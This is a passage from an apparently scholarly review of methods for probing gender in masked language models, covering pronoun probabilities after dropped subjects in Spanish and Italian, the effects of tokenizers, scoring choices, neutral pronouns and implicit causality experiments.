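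JSD(p) = ½ × [p log₂ p − (1 + p) log₂(1 + p) + 2]

The square root of the divergence can be used as a distance. For each masked word, Steinborn and colleagues subtract the distance in the less stereotypical sentence from the distance in the more stereotypical one. They average these differences over the words in a pair and then over all the pairs. A negative result means the model's predictions fit the stereotypical sentences better.

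They did not design the measure for dropped pronouns, but the same formula can compare "Ella" with "Él" at one mask:

| p(Ella) | p(Él) | Feminine share | Distance to "Ella" | Distance to "Él" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.913 | 0.950 | −0.037 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.486 | 0.702 | −0.216 |

A rank-based rule gives "feminine" in both rows, and the feminine share is the same. Only the divergence differs, because it also reflects the pronouns' total probability. In Spanish, that total is low largely because speakers usually leave the pronoun out, so the difference in divergence combines the model's information about gender with its information about pronoun use. The feminine share is the better measure of gender alone, provided the study also reports the total.

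The argument that a yes/no score loses information is stronger than the experimental evidence for it. Steinborn and colleagues tested two multilingual models on 212 sentence pairs in each of five languages. The average difference in distance was negative in all ten tests. When they reduced the same measure to a yes/no score, three of the ten results were 50, which would indicate no bias. But in those three tests, the average difference was no larger in size than its standard error, so there may have been no bias to detect.

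### When "he" and "the" become the same word

In Spanish, only an accent distinguishes "él" (he) from "el" (the). Some tokenizers delete accents before the text reaches the model, which turns "Él" and "El" into a single vocabulary item. If that item had the combined probability of the two words in the invented ranking, it would have 0.12 and move ahead of both "María" and "Ella". A program that read it as "he" would then reverse most of the earlier results:

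| Rule | Accents kept | Accents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top fill | no answer | no answer |
| First pronoun, k = 4 | no answer | masculine |
| First pronoun, k = 5 | feminine | masculine |
| Feminine share, pronouns only | 0.67, feminine | 0.33, masculine |
| Feminine share, with "María" | 0.82, feminine | 0.54, feminine |

Adding the probabilities of "El" ("the") and "Él" ("he") is a simplification, because a model trained on text without accents would produce its own ranking. A good model should also give the article little probability directly before a verb, where it is ungrammatical. But many Spanish writers leave the accent off capital letters, so even in a model that keeps accents, part of the probability of "El" at the start of a sentence may come from its use to mean "he".

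Removing accents also changes the model's input. "Estudió" (he or she studied) becomes "estudio", which means "I study" or the noun "study", so the verb ending no longer rules out "I" as the subject.

Whether this happens depends on the version of BERT. According to Google's release notes, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), "uncased" models convert text to lower case and remove accents, while "cased" models keep capitals and accents. For work in several languages, Google recommends the multilingual cased model over the uncased one.

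Some uncased models keep accents, though. The project page for *BETO*, a BERT model trained on Spanish, lists an uncased version, which converts text to lower case but keeps accents, so "él" and "el" stay separate. Uribe's *bertstem-copus-presenting / tokenizer_config.json* shows these settings for a model that reuses BETO's uncased tokenizer. In voize's *bert-base-german-uncased*, a later edit to the settings turned accent removal on, which makes "schön" (beautiful) identical to "schon" (already).

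The documentation of a Java library, Apache OpenNLP's *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*, gives a reason for the confusion. In Google's original code, accent removal follows the lower-case setting unless the user overrides it. The same documentation warns that skipping lower-casing and accent removal can cause a different error. An uncased vocabulary has no capitalised words, so each one becomes a special "unknown" token. A probe that looked up "Ella" in such a vocabulary could read the probability of the unknown token instead. Running "Él", "El" and "Ella" through the tokenizer before the experiment would reveal both problems.

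### How k and missing answers change F1

The choice of k can have a large effect on a model's reported score. Suppose a test has 100 dropped subjects that refer to women and 100 that refer to men. With a small k, a method answers "feminine" 50 times and is right 45 times. With a larger k, it finds more pronouns, answers "feminine" 90 times and is right 70 times. If c is the number of correct feminine answers, a the number of all feminine answers and n the number of women in the test, the formula for F1 simplifies to:

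F1 = 2c / (a + n)

The small k gives a score of 90 / 150, or 60%, and the larger k gives 140 / 190, or 74%. Precision falls from 90% to 78%, but recall rises from 45% to 70%. Always answering "feminine" would score 67% on this test, so the same model is below that baseline with the small k and above it with the larger one. The 14-point gap is nearly as wide as the 17-point range of scores that Webster and Pitler report for untuned BERT.

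Feminine F1 treats a missing answer exactly like the answer "masculine". If the subject is a woman, both count as a miss, and if he is a man, neither counts as a false feminine answer. Some researchers may prefer to leave such cases out of the test or to fill in a default. Suppose that with the small k the method gives no answer for 50 of the women and 50 of the men. It labels 45 of the remaining women and 45 of the remaining men correctly, and gets 5 of each wrong. The score then depends on the treatment of the 100 missing answers:

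| Treatment of missing answers | Feminine F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60% | 45% |
| Change them to "masculine" | 60% | 70% |
| Toss a coin for each | 70% | 70% |
| Change them to "feminine" | 76% | 70% |
| Leave them out of the test | 90% | 90% |

The model's predictions are the same in every row. The 90% fairly describes the method's reliability when it answers, but only if the reader also learns that it answered half of the cases. Changing the missing answers to "feminine" beats the 67% baseline without using the text any further, which is another reason to report accuracy next to F1.

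### Putting the gender in the sentence instead

Researchers can instead mention a man or a woman in the sentence, mask some other word, and check whether the fills differ, so they don't need to find a gendered word in the ranking. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, call their version DisCo, short for "discovery of correlations". One of their templates is "PERSON studied BLANK at college". They replace PERSON with many women's and men's names, such as "Maria", and let the model fill the blank.

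DisCo uses only the top three fills for each name because models differ in how they spread probability over their fills. For each fill, a chi-squared test checks whether the model produced it significantly more often for one gender. Because there are many tests, DisCo applies a stricter threshold for significance. The score is the number of fills associated with gender, averaged over the templates.

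The smaller of the two original BERT models scored 3.7 with names, but only 0.8 when phrases such as "the poetess" replaced them. As a check, Webster and colleagues assigned the names and phrases to random groups instead of genders, and the score never exceeded 0.1. The models consistently associated some subjects, including "art" and "music", with one gender.

This design would suit Spanish because it needs no inserted pronoun, so the test sentence stays as a Spanish speaker would write it. A researcher could compare the fills for "María nació en Sevilla. Estudió MASK." with those for the same text about José. A consistent difference over many names would show that something about the names had affected the prediction after the dropped subject. Finding no difference would show much less, since women and men can study the same subjects and a model may encode the person's gender without it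 affecting this blank.

The two designs also differ in whether a name should affect the prediction. A name like María should change the prediction when the mask stands for a pronoun, but Webster and colleagues count the same influence against the model when the mask stands for a field of study. Their test also relies on templates, and Kaneko and colleagues found that tests based on templates and word lists considerably overestimate bias, which they attribute to the unnatural sentences.

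### What a study needs to report

Readers need the full word list behind a score, including any names. Webster and colleagues retrained the larger BERT model on text in which they had also swapped gendered words such as "man" and "woman". Its DisCo score fell from 1.0 to 0.1 for phrases, but only from 3.4 to 3.1 for names. A study that used only the phrases would have reported that the problem was almost gone.

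A study also has to give the value of k and the reason for choosing it, ideally with results for several values. It should report the number of missing answers separately for women and men, and explain how it scored them. For each pronoun, *Repairing Pronouns in Translation with BERT-Based Post-Editing* reports precision, recall and the share of the correct labels that it makes up, which is enough to compare the scores with those from always giving the same answer. If a study corrects for the prior, it should print the sentence with the extra masks, because that sentence determines the correction.

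The report should also give the exact model name, the tokenizer's settings for capitals and accents, and the punctuation of the test sentences. When Steinborn and colleagues deleted the last character of every sentence in an English test, usually a full stop, the yes/no scores of five models changed by 0.5 to 2.5 points. If a researcher publishes the probabilities of "ella" and "él" for every sentence, with and without the informative word, others can recompute the feminine share and the corrected score. To apply a top-k rule, they would also need the rank of each pronoun.

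## Which words count as evidence of gender?

Every scoring rule relies on a list of words that count as feminine or masculine. Even using the shortest list, "ella" and "él", depends on the assumption that a feminine pronoun refers to a woman and a masculine one to a man, which is often false for grammatical reasons.

### Pronouns that agree with a noun

One example is "La víctima, Juan Pérez, salió del hospital el lunes. Declaró el martes." (The victim, Juan Pérez, left hospital on Monday. He testified on Tuesday.) If BERT ranks "ella" (she) as the most likely word before "declaró", it may have failed to use the name, or it may have matched the pronoun to the feminine noun "víctima". A test that accepts only "masculine" as correct counts both as the same error.

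A pronoun that refers to a thing gets its gender only from the noun. An English "it" that stands for a table becomes "elle" in French because the French noun "table" is feminine. *Findings of the 2016 WMT Shared Task on Cross-lingual Pronoun Prediction* (2019) reports that predicting French and German pronouns from English was harder than the reverse, and suggests this kind of agreement as one reason.

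Cao and Daumé III note that in languages like Spanish, feminine nouns for people mostly refer to women and masculine ones mostly to men. Grammatical agreement therefore usually gives the right pronoun for a person, which makes it hard to distinguish from tracking the person's gender. After "María es médica" (María is a doctor), "ella" (she) fits both the woman and the ending of "médica". Only nouns such as "víctima" (victim) or "persona" (person), whose grammatical gender stays the same whoever they refer to, can separate the two explanations.

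### Masculine forms for people in general

"Un buen médico escucha. No interrumpe." means "A good doctor listens and does not interrupt." The second sentence drops its subject, and a Spanish speaker would put it back as "él", although the text isn't about a man or anyone in particular. Spanish also uses the masculine for a person whose gender the speaker does not know.

A masculine fill is therefore weaker evidence than a feminine one. Suppose a test has 50 texts about women, 50 about men and 20 about people in general. A model ranks "ella" above "él" for 40 of the texts about women and 5 of the texts about men, and ranks "él" higher for the rest. Of the 45 texts where "ella" ranks higher, 40 (89%) are about women, but only 45 of the 75 texts where "él" ranks higher (60%) are about men.

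Job titles cause the same difficulty. In Dutch, "loodgieter" (plumber) was historically masculine but is now used for anyone. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and found that its internal representations of such titles leaned male even when the sentence was about a woman. Word endings don't always show gender either. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) lists French endings such as "-teur" for men and "-trice" for women, but "-iste" and "-aire" are the same for both.

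### One form with several meanings

The Italian pronoun "lei" means "she", but it is also the polite "you" for both men and women. In "Buongiorno, dottor Rossi. MASK ha dormito bene?" (Good morning, Dr Rossi. Did you sleep well?), "lei" is the natural fill, and Dr Rossi is a man. A program that treats "lei" as "she" would label him feminine. The verb doesn't distinguish the two meanings, because polite "lei" takes the same third-person form as "she".

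In Dutch, "zij" means both "she" and "they", but the verb usually shows which is meant. "Zij werkt" is "she works" and "zij werken" is "they work". German "sie" behaves much the same. A researcher who masks a pronoun before a singular verb can therefore use these forms, but separating the meanings is harder for one who studies the words' internal vectors. Klein and colleagues left "zij" and "haar" ("her" or "hair") out of their 60 pairs of gendered words. They could have used grammatical tags to select the right meaning, but all the meanings of a word start from the same vector in BERT and separate only as the network processes the context, so traces of "hair" might have remained in the vectors for "her".

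### Why an English test failed in German

In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt applied a test of job stereotypes that works in English to German as well. They chose 60 jobs from US labour statistics for 2019. Women made up between 88.3% and 98.7% of workers in 20 of the jobs, between 0.7% and 3.3% in another 20, and close to half in the last 20. They combined each job with 18 expressions for people, such as "my mother", in five templates, such as "PERSON works as a PROFESSION", which gave 5,400 sentences in each language.

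For each sentence they computed the association score from Kurita and colleagues, using the sentence with the job masked as the baseline. A positive value means that the job title made the person word more probable. The averages were:

| Workers in the job | English, words for women | English, words for men | German, words for women | German, words for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
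| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| About equal | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |

The English scores follow the labour statistics. In jobs that mostly men do, words for women score −0.83, which means the job title lowers their probability to about 44% of what it was (exp(−0.83) ≈ 0.44). But even in jobs with about as many women as men, words for women score −0.35, while words for men stay near zero. The researchers take this as a sign that the "default" worker in BERT's English is a man. Single words can also mislead. The job title "taper" gave odd results, probably because the word more often means "narrow towards a point".

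In German, the scores barely depend on whether mostly women or mostly men do a job. Words for women score about 2.1 and words for men about 1.4 in all three groups. The researchers attribute this to the job titles, which they translated into masculine or feminine forms to match the person. The word "Feuerwehrfrau" (female firefighter), for example, is enough to show that the masked person is a woman. It makes words for women about eight times as probable, regardless of how many firefighters are women. The masculine form also indicates gender, but less clearly, because it is the base form from which German usually derives the feminine.

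The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but the near-identical scores fit it well. The masking may have distorted the German scores further. The researchers masked the person word but not the word before it, so the "meine" of "meine Mutter" (my mother) stayed visible. "Meine" is a feminine form, which indicates the gender even in the baseline sentence. The German score therefore measures only what the job title adds to that clue.

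In a test of dropped subjects, a job title marked for gender is a legitimate clue. A translator who reads "María es médica. Trabaja en Sevilla." can use the ending of "médica" as well as the name. But a high rank for "ella" after such a sentence does not show whether BERT associates doctors with women, since the rank may reflect only a match between two endings.

### What adjectives reveal in Spanish

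Spanish marks gender on even more words than German does. *MarIA and BETO are sexist* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2023) illustrates this with a sentence about a secretary. Changing "this man" to "this woman" alters one word in English, but in Spanish "este hombre, el secretario" becomes "esta mujer, la secretaria", and all four words change. A translated English test therefore could not isolate the link between a gender and a job.

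They instead compared the adjectives that 20 Spanish models predict for men and women. They combined eight templates with 12 pairs of subjects, such as "el chico" and "la chica" (the boy, the girl), to make 96 pairs of sentences. One pair is "Él ha conseguido el trabajo ya que es muy MASK" (he got the job because he is very MASK) and the same sentence with "ella" (she). For each sentence they took the ten most probable fills, kept the adjectives and sorted them by meaning. One measure used the fills' probabilities, and another gave ten points to the top fill, nine to the next, and so on.

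Adjectives about the body scored higher for women in all 20 models by rank and in 19 by probability. Adjectives about behaviour scored higher for men in 11 models by probability. In one version of MarIA, the top eight fills for "the girl is the most MASK" all describe looks, compared with half of those for the boy. When the subject is a male teacher, the same model's top fill is "sabio" (wise), with a probability of 0.32. For a female teacher, "sabia" comes seventh, with a probability of 0.03, behind words such as "bonita" (pretty) and "guapa" (good-looking).

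The finding about bodies is consistent, but the amount of evidence differs between models. In the sentences about men, 92% of one model's fills were adjectives, compared with 27% for a model trained on legal texts. The researchers also relied on their own judgement to sort the words, and found one of their three classification schemes of little use.

This study compares the adjectives' meanings rather than their endings, because the endings would show the gender whatever the adjective means. "Sabia", for example, has to agree with "maestra". *What an Elegant Bridge* (2024) tests whether adjectives reveal a noun's grammatical gender, and it first translates them into English so that a classifier cannot use the difference between "bonito" and "bonita".

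In a test of dropped subjects, an adjective's gender ending could be the evidence the researcher wants. In "María nació en Sevilla. Está MASK." the fill might be "cansada" or "cansado" (tired), and the feminine form's share of the pair's combined probability indicates the subject's gender without an inserted pronoun. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues used one such template, "Desde que la conozco siempre ha sido muy MASK" (since I have known her, she has always been very MASK). Its subject is dropped, and "la" is the only sign that the person is a woman. They pooled the results with those from the other templates.

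Such a probe would need carefully chosen adjectives. Many Spanish adjectives have the same form for both genders, including six of MarIA's ten fills for the male teacher, such as "grande" (big) and "inteligente" (intelligent). Only four of the fills for the female teacher do, partly because many of the others describe beauty. Adding up all feminine and all masculine adjectives would therefore mix the gender of the person with stereotypes about that gender. Comparing the two forms of the same adjective avoids this.

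The adjective may also agree with something other than the person. Another template is "Él es una persona MASK" (he is a MASK person), where the adjective has to be feminine because "persona" is. Twelve of the 96 sentences about men have this form. A program that inferred gender from the adjective's ending would label these men as feminine if the model's grammar was correct.

### Adding a neutral option

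Comparing "he" with "she" ignores every other pronoun. Suppose an English model fills the mask in "My friend said MASK would be late" and gives "they" a probability of 0.40, "he" 0.30 and "she" 0.20. The feminine share is 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.40, so the label is "masculine", although "they" had the highest probability. In practice "they" may not rank first. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) reports that English models gave "he" the highest probability after a neutral singular expression.

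Watson, Beekhuizen and Stevenson (2023), in *What social attitudes about gender does BERT encode?*, compared BERT with people who could choose a gender-neutral word. They used data from two earlier experiments in which US English speakers also answered questions about their attitudes to gender. In one experiment, 301 people completed sentences such as "Sally is a ___ from Utah" with "firewoman", "fireman" or "firefighter".

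These words have different numbers of pieces, so a single mask would not give a fair comparison. Watson and colleagues put each variant V into the sentence, masked the other words one at a time and multiplied their probabilities. The product, P(C | V), estimates how well the context C fits the variant. They then weighted it by P(V), the variant's share of the uses of all the variants in text like BERT's training data:

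P(V | C) = P(C | V) × P(V) / Σ P(C | V′) × P(V′)

For men's names, BERT's preferences resembled people's. For women's names, it chose masculine forms such as "fireman" far more often than any group of participants did, probably because those forms are so common. Watson and colleagues also tested pairs such as "actor" and "actress", and in two of these BERT made the opposite error, preferring "heiress" and "hostess" even for men. They suspect that BERT ranked "heir" lower because the word normally appears in phrases like "heir to the throne". If so, "heiress" ranked higher for a reason unrelated to the person's gender.

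In the other experiment, 160 people rated how natural "they" sounded in sentences such as "My friend said they would be coming late to dinner". Watson and colleagues masked "they" in 335 sentences and measured its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability BERT assigned to it. People rated "they" most natural after plurals and after expressions such as "every dentist", and BERT's surprisal was lowest there too. Surprisal was higher after a gendered expression ("my sister") than after a neutral one, and higher for somebody close ("my friend") than for somebody distant ("the dentist").

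BERT's surprisal matched people's ratings least closely in the group most accepting of nonbinary gender. The correlation was −0.43 for that group, compared with −0.59 and −0.60 for the groups with low and medium acceptance. A more negative correlation means a closer match, since a surprising word should get a low rating. The results cover only one BERT model. BERT's "they" could also refer to people outside the sentence, although the effects of closeness and gender suggest that it depends on the person mentioned.

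Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022), in *How Conservative are Language Models?*, studied neutral pronouns in three languages. They started with 384 Swedish sentence pairs from an eye-tracking study, which had found no evidence that readers had more trouble with the neutral pronoun "hen" than with "han" (he) or "hon" (she). They translated the pairs into English and Danish and ran a BERT model for each language. The table gives the perplexity, which rises as a model finds the words less probable, relative to the same sentences with "he" or "she":

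| Language | Pronoun | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | hen | 1.80 |
| English | they | 1.49 |
| English | xe | 2.37 |
| Danish | de (they) | 1.21 |
| Danish | høn | 3.35 |

"Xe" and "høn" are neopronouns, new words that some people use instead of "he" or "she". All the increases are statistically significant, but a rare word raises perplexity even when a model has correctly connected it to a person. The other tests gave mixed results. In an English test of whether one statement follows from another, replacing the pronouns with "they" lowered a multilingual BERT's accuracy only from 83.3% to 83.2%. Brandl and colleagues also tested a separate program that finds whom a pronoun refers to. It was right for 43.8% of sentences with "he", 42.9% with "she", 27.9% with "they" and none with "xe".

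More recent work gives BERT an example of the right pronoun first. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, used texts such as "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full", followed by a sentence about the accountant with a gap. They filled the gap with each of four pronouns in turn and took the version with the highest score. They did this instead of using a single mask because BERT may split "xe" into two pieces or treat it as unknown. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

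*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) summarises Gautam and colleagues' results as a steady decline in accuracy from "he" to "she", "they" and "xe", but most models of BERT's type do not follow that order. The larger BERT was right for 78% of the texts with "xe" and only 60% of those with "they", a difference that Gautam and colleagues do not explain. The "xe" score is far higher than those on an older benchmark, where models were less than 10% accurate on neopronouns, according to *Do They Understand Them?* (2025). However, the older benchmark tests a different task, since it states which pronouns a person uses, while Gautam and colleagues show one in use.

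"They" is ambiguous, like Dutch "zij", so a researcher who adds it to the list has to work out whether it refers to one person. Current language models can help. Hartmann (2026) asked people and models whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic or about one specific person (*Who is the Pronoun Pro?*). The best model, Kimi K3, was right in 94.5% of cases, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the human annotators. Hartmann excluded comments where the context did not settle the answer.

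### Pronouns or gender labels?

Cao and Daumé III do not treat pronouns as gender labels. When a text uses "she" for someone, they report the pronoun rather than calling the person female. Some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" elsewhere, and some people's pronouns change over time.

Cao and Daumé III also see a problem for research. In their sample of about 150 papers that mention gender, 58% dealt with gender as a social category. Of the 84 papers they checked for binary treatment of gender, 93% treated it as binary. They then ran five programs for finding coreference (which expressions refer to the same person) on 95 documents that include many people who use pronouns other than "he" and "she". The programs detected at least 95% of the forms of "he" and "she", about 90% of those of "they", and on average 13% of the neopronouns. Binary labels may have contributed to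 the low rate for neopronouns by keeping them out of training and test data, but neopronouns are also rare in ordinary text.

A mask-fill study could follow their advice with little extra work by reporting how often "ella" ranked above "él" when the text used feminine forms for the person. The arithmetic would be the same as before. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) describes a similar test in English, which picks whichever of "he", "she", "they" and "xe" gives the text the lowest perplexity. A Spanish study could add "elle", a neutral pronoun that some speakers use. In a multilingual BERT this would create another ambiguity, because "elle" is also the French word for "she".

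The argument for keeping two labels comes from translation, the task for which Webster and Pitler built their classifier. If a Spanish biography calls Marie Curie "hija" (daughter) and "científica" (woman scientist), "she" is the right translation, and "they" would omit information that the Spanish reader has. The argument fails when the text has no such clues. *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations* (2020) points out that a system forced to choose in that case shows only the gender it defaults to. In English, the system could use "they" instead.

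Even where the text supplies a gender, a translator into English needs a pronoun rather than a gender label, and the classifier in *Repairing Pronouns in Translation with BERT-Based Post-Editing* predicts the pronoun directly. A label is more useful for translation into languages where other words have to agree. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (2025) notes that in languages such as Italian and French, nouns, verbs and adjectives may all need to match the person's gender, and the grammar may offer only masculine and feminine forms. A French translator of "Nació en Varsovia", for example, has to choose between "né" and "née" for "born" as well as choosing a pronoun.

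## Does a low-ranked pronoun mean that BERT does not know the gender?

The better BERT has learned that Spanish speakers usually drop subject pronouns, the less probability it should give to any pronoun before a verb. The probe still requires BERT to predict a word there, where Spanish normally has none. In the María example, a low rank for "ella" (she) may mean that BERT has not connected the verb with María, or only that it has learned that Spanish usually omits the pronoun.

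These two explanations correspond to two factors in the pronoun's probability:

p(ella) = P × F

P is the total probability of "ella" (she) and "él" (he), or of their English equivalents, and F is the feminine pronoun's share of P. Suppose that replacing José with María raises F from 0.2 to 0.8. If P is 0.9, as it might be in English, the probability of "she" rises from 0.18 to 0.72. If P is 0.05, as it might be in Spanish, the probability of "ella" rises from 0.01 to 0.04. F changes by the same amount in both cases, but the raw probabilities show a large effect in English and almost none in Spanish.

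### Implicit causality in four languages

Davis and van Schijndel met this problem when they studied implicit causality, the tendency of some verbs to suggest which of two people caused an event. In "Lavender frightened Kate because she was so terrifying", English speakers overwhelmingly take "she" to be Lavender, so verbs like "frightened" are called subject-biased. In "Lavender admired Kate because she was so amazing", they take "she" to be Kate, so verbs like "admired" are called object-biased. Psychologists have found much the same biases in many languages.

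The bias is only a tendency, and the rest of the sentence can override it. According to *John praised Mary because he?* (2021), people take longer to identify the referent when the stated cause contradicts the verb's bias, and the English models with the strongest bias also have trouble with such sentences. In the María example, by contrast, the text determines the answer, so a model could lack the bias and still choose "ella".

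Every test sentence paired a man with a woman, as in "the man admired the woman because MASK was there", so the pronoun showed which person the model favoured. Davis and van Schijndel used 14 pairs of nouns, such as "husband" and "wife", and put each noun in both positions, so that a general preference for "he" would cancel out in the averages. They took the verbs from experiments with people, including 61 Spanish, 40 Italian and 59 Chinese verbs. These are the average probabilities:

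| Model | Object's pronoun after "admired" verbs | Object's pronoun after "frightened" verbs | Subject's pronoun after "admired" verbs | Subject's pronoun after "frightened" verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| English RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Chinese BERT | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| BETO (Spanish) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
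| RuPERTa (Spanish) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Italian BERT | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| UmBERTo (Italian) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| GilBERTo (Italian) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

In English BERT, a pronoun referring to the subject is twice as probable after verbs like "frightened" as after verbs like "admired". Both Chinese models show the same doubling. The Spanish and Italian models show small differences or none. The largest is 0.07, for the object's pronoun in BETO. A multilingual BERT shows no implicit causality in any of the four languages.

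Davis and van Schijndel explain this pattern as a competition between implicit causality, which makes a particular pronoun more probable, and pro-drop, which makes every subject pronoun less probable. Their counts of expressed subjects fit this explanation, with pronouns more common in Chinese (8%) than in Spanish (2%) or Italian (3%). But 8% is low, and *The role of grammatical role and thematic role predictability* gives more direct support. When Mandarin speakers in that study continued sentences with implicit causality verbs after "because", they used a dropped pronoun only 1.4% of the time. Dropped pronouns are therefore probably rare at that point in the sentences a Chinese model is trained on.

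BETO doesn't fit the explanation so well. After "admired" verbs it gives the two pronouns a total of 0.58, slightly more than Chinese BERT's 0.52, yet its subject pronoun shows no effect. Weak effects also occur in languages without pro-drop. German normally requires a subject pronoun, but *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs* (2025) found human-like pronoun preferences only in the largest German-only model it tested, with 6.4 billion parameters. *This isn't the bias you're looking for* (Zarrieß, Gröner and colleagues, 2022) examined whether name and gender biases could distort such tests in German. In English the effect can be extreme. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's pronoun referred to the object in 95% of completions after verbs like "fear" and in almost none after verbs like "scare".

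### Training the models to expect pronouns

To test their explanation, Davis and van Schijndel weakened the models' preference for dropped subjects. They searched Spanish and Italian treebanks for conjugated verbs without a subject and inserted a pronoun that matched the verb's person and number. They added 5,559 pronouns to 4,000 Spanish sentences and 4,608 to 3,798 Italian ones. Then they fine-tuned each model on the altered sentences, using BERT's original training task.

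The effects grew in all three Italian models. In Italian BERT, the object's pronoun now had 0.63 after "admired" verbs and 0.56 after "frightened" verbs, and the subject's pronoun had 0.26 and 0.32. RuPERTa still showed no effect, with 0.48 for the object's pronoun after both kinds of verb.

The result for BETO is unclear. Davis and van Schijndel write that an effect on the subject's pronoun appeared, but the averages in their appendix show the opposite, with 0.16 after "admired" verbs and 0.13 after "frightened" verbs. The two numbers may be swapped, since the confidence interval beside them agrees with the text. BETO's effect on the object's pronoun was present from the start and stayed about the same size.

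They also ran the experiment in reverse. They deleted 5,984 subject pronouns from 4,000 English sentences and 1,083 from 935 Chinese ones, and fine-tuned the English and Chinese models on the result. The English text was about 67,000 tokens, which is tiny next to BERT's original training text. In most cases, the differences between the two kinds of verb shrank. In English RoBERTa, the gap for the subject's pronoun fell from 0.12 to 0.03. In Chinese BERT, the object's pronoun ended up at 0.23 after both kinds of verb.

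Davis and van Schijndel conclude that most of the Spanish and Italian models had learned implicit causality but did not use it because they gave pro-drop too much weight.

### Did the fine-tuning reveal the effect or create it?

Fine-tuning can change what a model has learned as well as reveal it. Mosbach and Khokhlova (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, tested BERT and two related models before and after fine-tuning. For some linguistic properties, accuracy changed so much that they suspected fine-tuning had added or removed knowledge.

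Several controls make this unlikely in the Spanish and Italian experiments. Davis and van Schijndel removed every sentence that contained one of the test verbs, so the models could not have learned the biases of those verbs from the new text. They also alternated the gender of the inserted pronouns, so the choice between "he" and "she" did not depend on the person in the sentence. If anything, this should have taught the models to pay less attention to the antecedent. When they fine-tuned the models on the same sentences without the extra pronouns, the results changed little.

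RuPERTa provides another, unplanned control. The training raised its total probability for the two pronouns after "admired" verbs from 0.15 to 0.77, but no implicit causality effect appeared. Making pronouns more probable is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

The better test is whether the preference was visible before any fine-tuning. The published averages allow a rough answer. Dividing the probability of the object's pronoun by the total for both pronouns gives the object's share, which is calculated like the feminine share and leaves out how probable pronouns are in general. In the last two columns, the percentage for "admired" verbs comes before the one for "frightened" verbs:

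| Model | Total for both pronouns, before | Total for both pronouns, after | Object's share, before | Object's share, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian BERT | 0.30 | 0.89 | 70%, 63% | 71%, 64% |
| UmBERTo | 0.07 | 0.86 | 87%, 71% | 78%, 67% |
| GilBERTo | 0.46 | 0.94 | 57%, 53% | 57%, 53% |
| BETO | 0.58 | 0.89 | 91%, 90% | 82%, 84% |
| RuPERTa | 0.15 | 0.77 | 60%, 63% | 62%, 62% |

(The totals are for "admired" verbs.)

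In Italian BERT, fine-tuning tripled the probability of the pronouns and hardly changed the preference between them. The gap between 0.21 and 0.19 grew to one between 0.63 and 0.56 mostly because both numbers tripled. GilBERTo shows the same pattern. This is good evidence that fine-tuning did not create the effect in these two models. Fine-tuning was also unnecessary for finding the effect, because comparing only "he" with "she" would have shown it in the original models.

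The reverse experiment also looks different by this measure. Chinese BERT's object share was 79% after "admired" verbs and 64% after "frightened" verbs. After training on text without pronouns, the shares were 85% and 68%. The effect that seemed to vanish when only the object's pronoun was considered still appears in the object share. English RoBERTa went from 65% and 49% to 69% and 55%. The gap clearly narrowed only in Chinese RoBERTa, from 14 points to 9. English BERT is hard to judge because one of its published averages does not fit its own confidence interval.

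These shares are ratios of averages, which can differ from the average of each sentence's ratio. Rounding also matters when the numbers are small, so UmBERTo's gap of 16 points before fine-tuning could be anything from about 7 to 24. Davis and van Schijndel published their sentences and code, so another researcher could resolve both problems by calculating the share for each sentence.

Whether "dormant" is the right word depends on what a test is meant to measure. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) separates two goals in tests of verb agreement. One is to check whether a model gives the correct form of any verb, however rare. The other is to check whether the verbs it is likely to produce have the correct form. For pronouns, the share serves the first goal, because it compares "he" with "she" even if the model would almost never produce either, and the raw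 probability serves the second. An Italian model can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Davis later presented implicit causality less favourably, in a 2022 dissertation that uses it as one of three cases in which models trained only to predict words fall short of human linguistic knowledge. The two accounts are compatible if human knowledge includes the right balance between constraints.

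Using the share also leaves part of the gap between languages. Implicit causality moves the object's share by 18 points in English BERT, but only by 7 in Italian BERT and 1 in BETO. Low pronoun probabilities cannot explain this remaining difference, because the share already adjusts for them.

### An inserted pronoun can point to somebody else

Part of the remaining difference may arise because dropped and expressed pronouns tend to refer to different people in Italian. Cairncross, Vogelzang and Tsimpli (2025), in *Attrition as bias strengthening*, discuss sentences like "Marta wrote to Piera frequently when she was in the United States." In Italian, the writer can drop "she" or express it as "lei". In one experiment they cite, Italian speakers took a dropped pronoun to refer to the subject, here Marta, 80% of the time, and an expressed pronoun to refer to somebody else 83% of the time. Two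 later experiments found the same tendencies, at 75% to 86% for dropped pronouns and 61% to 80% for expressed ones.

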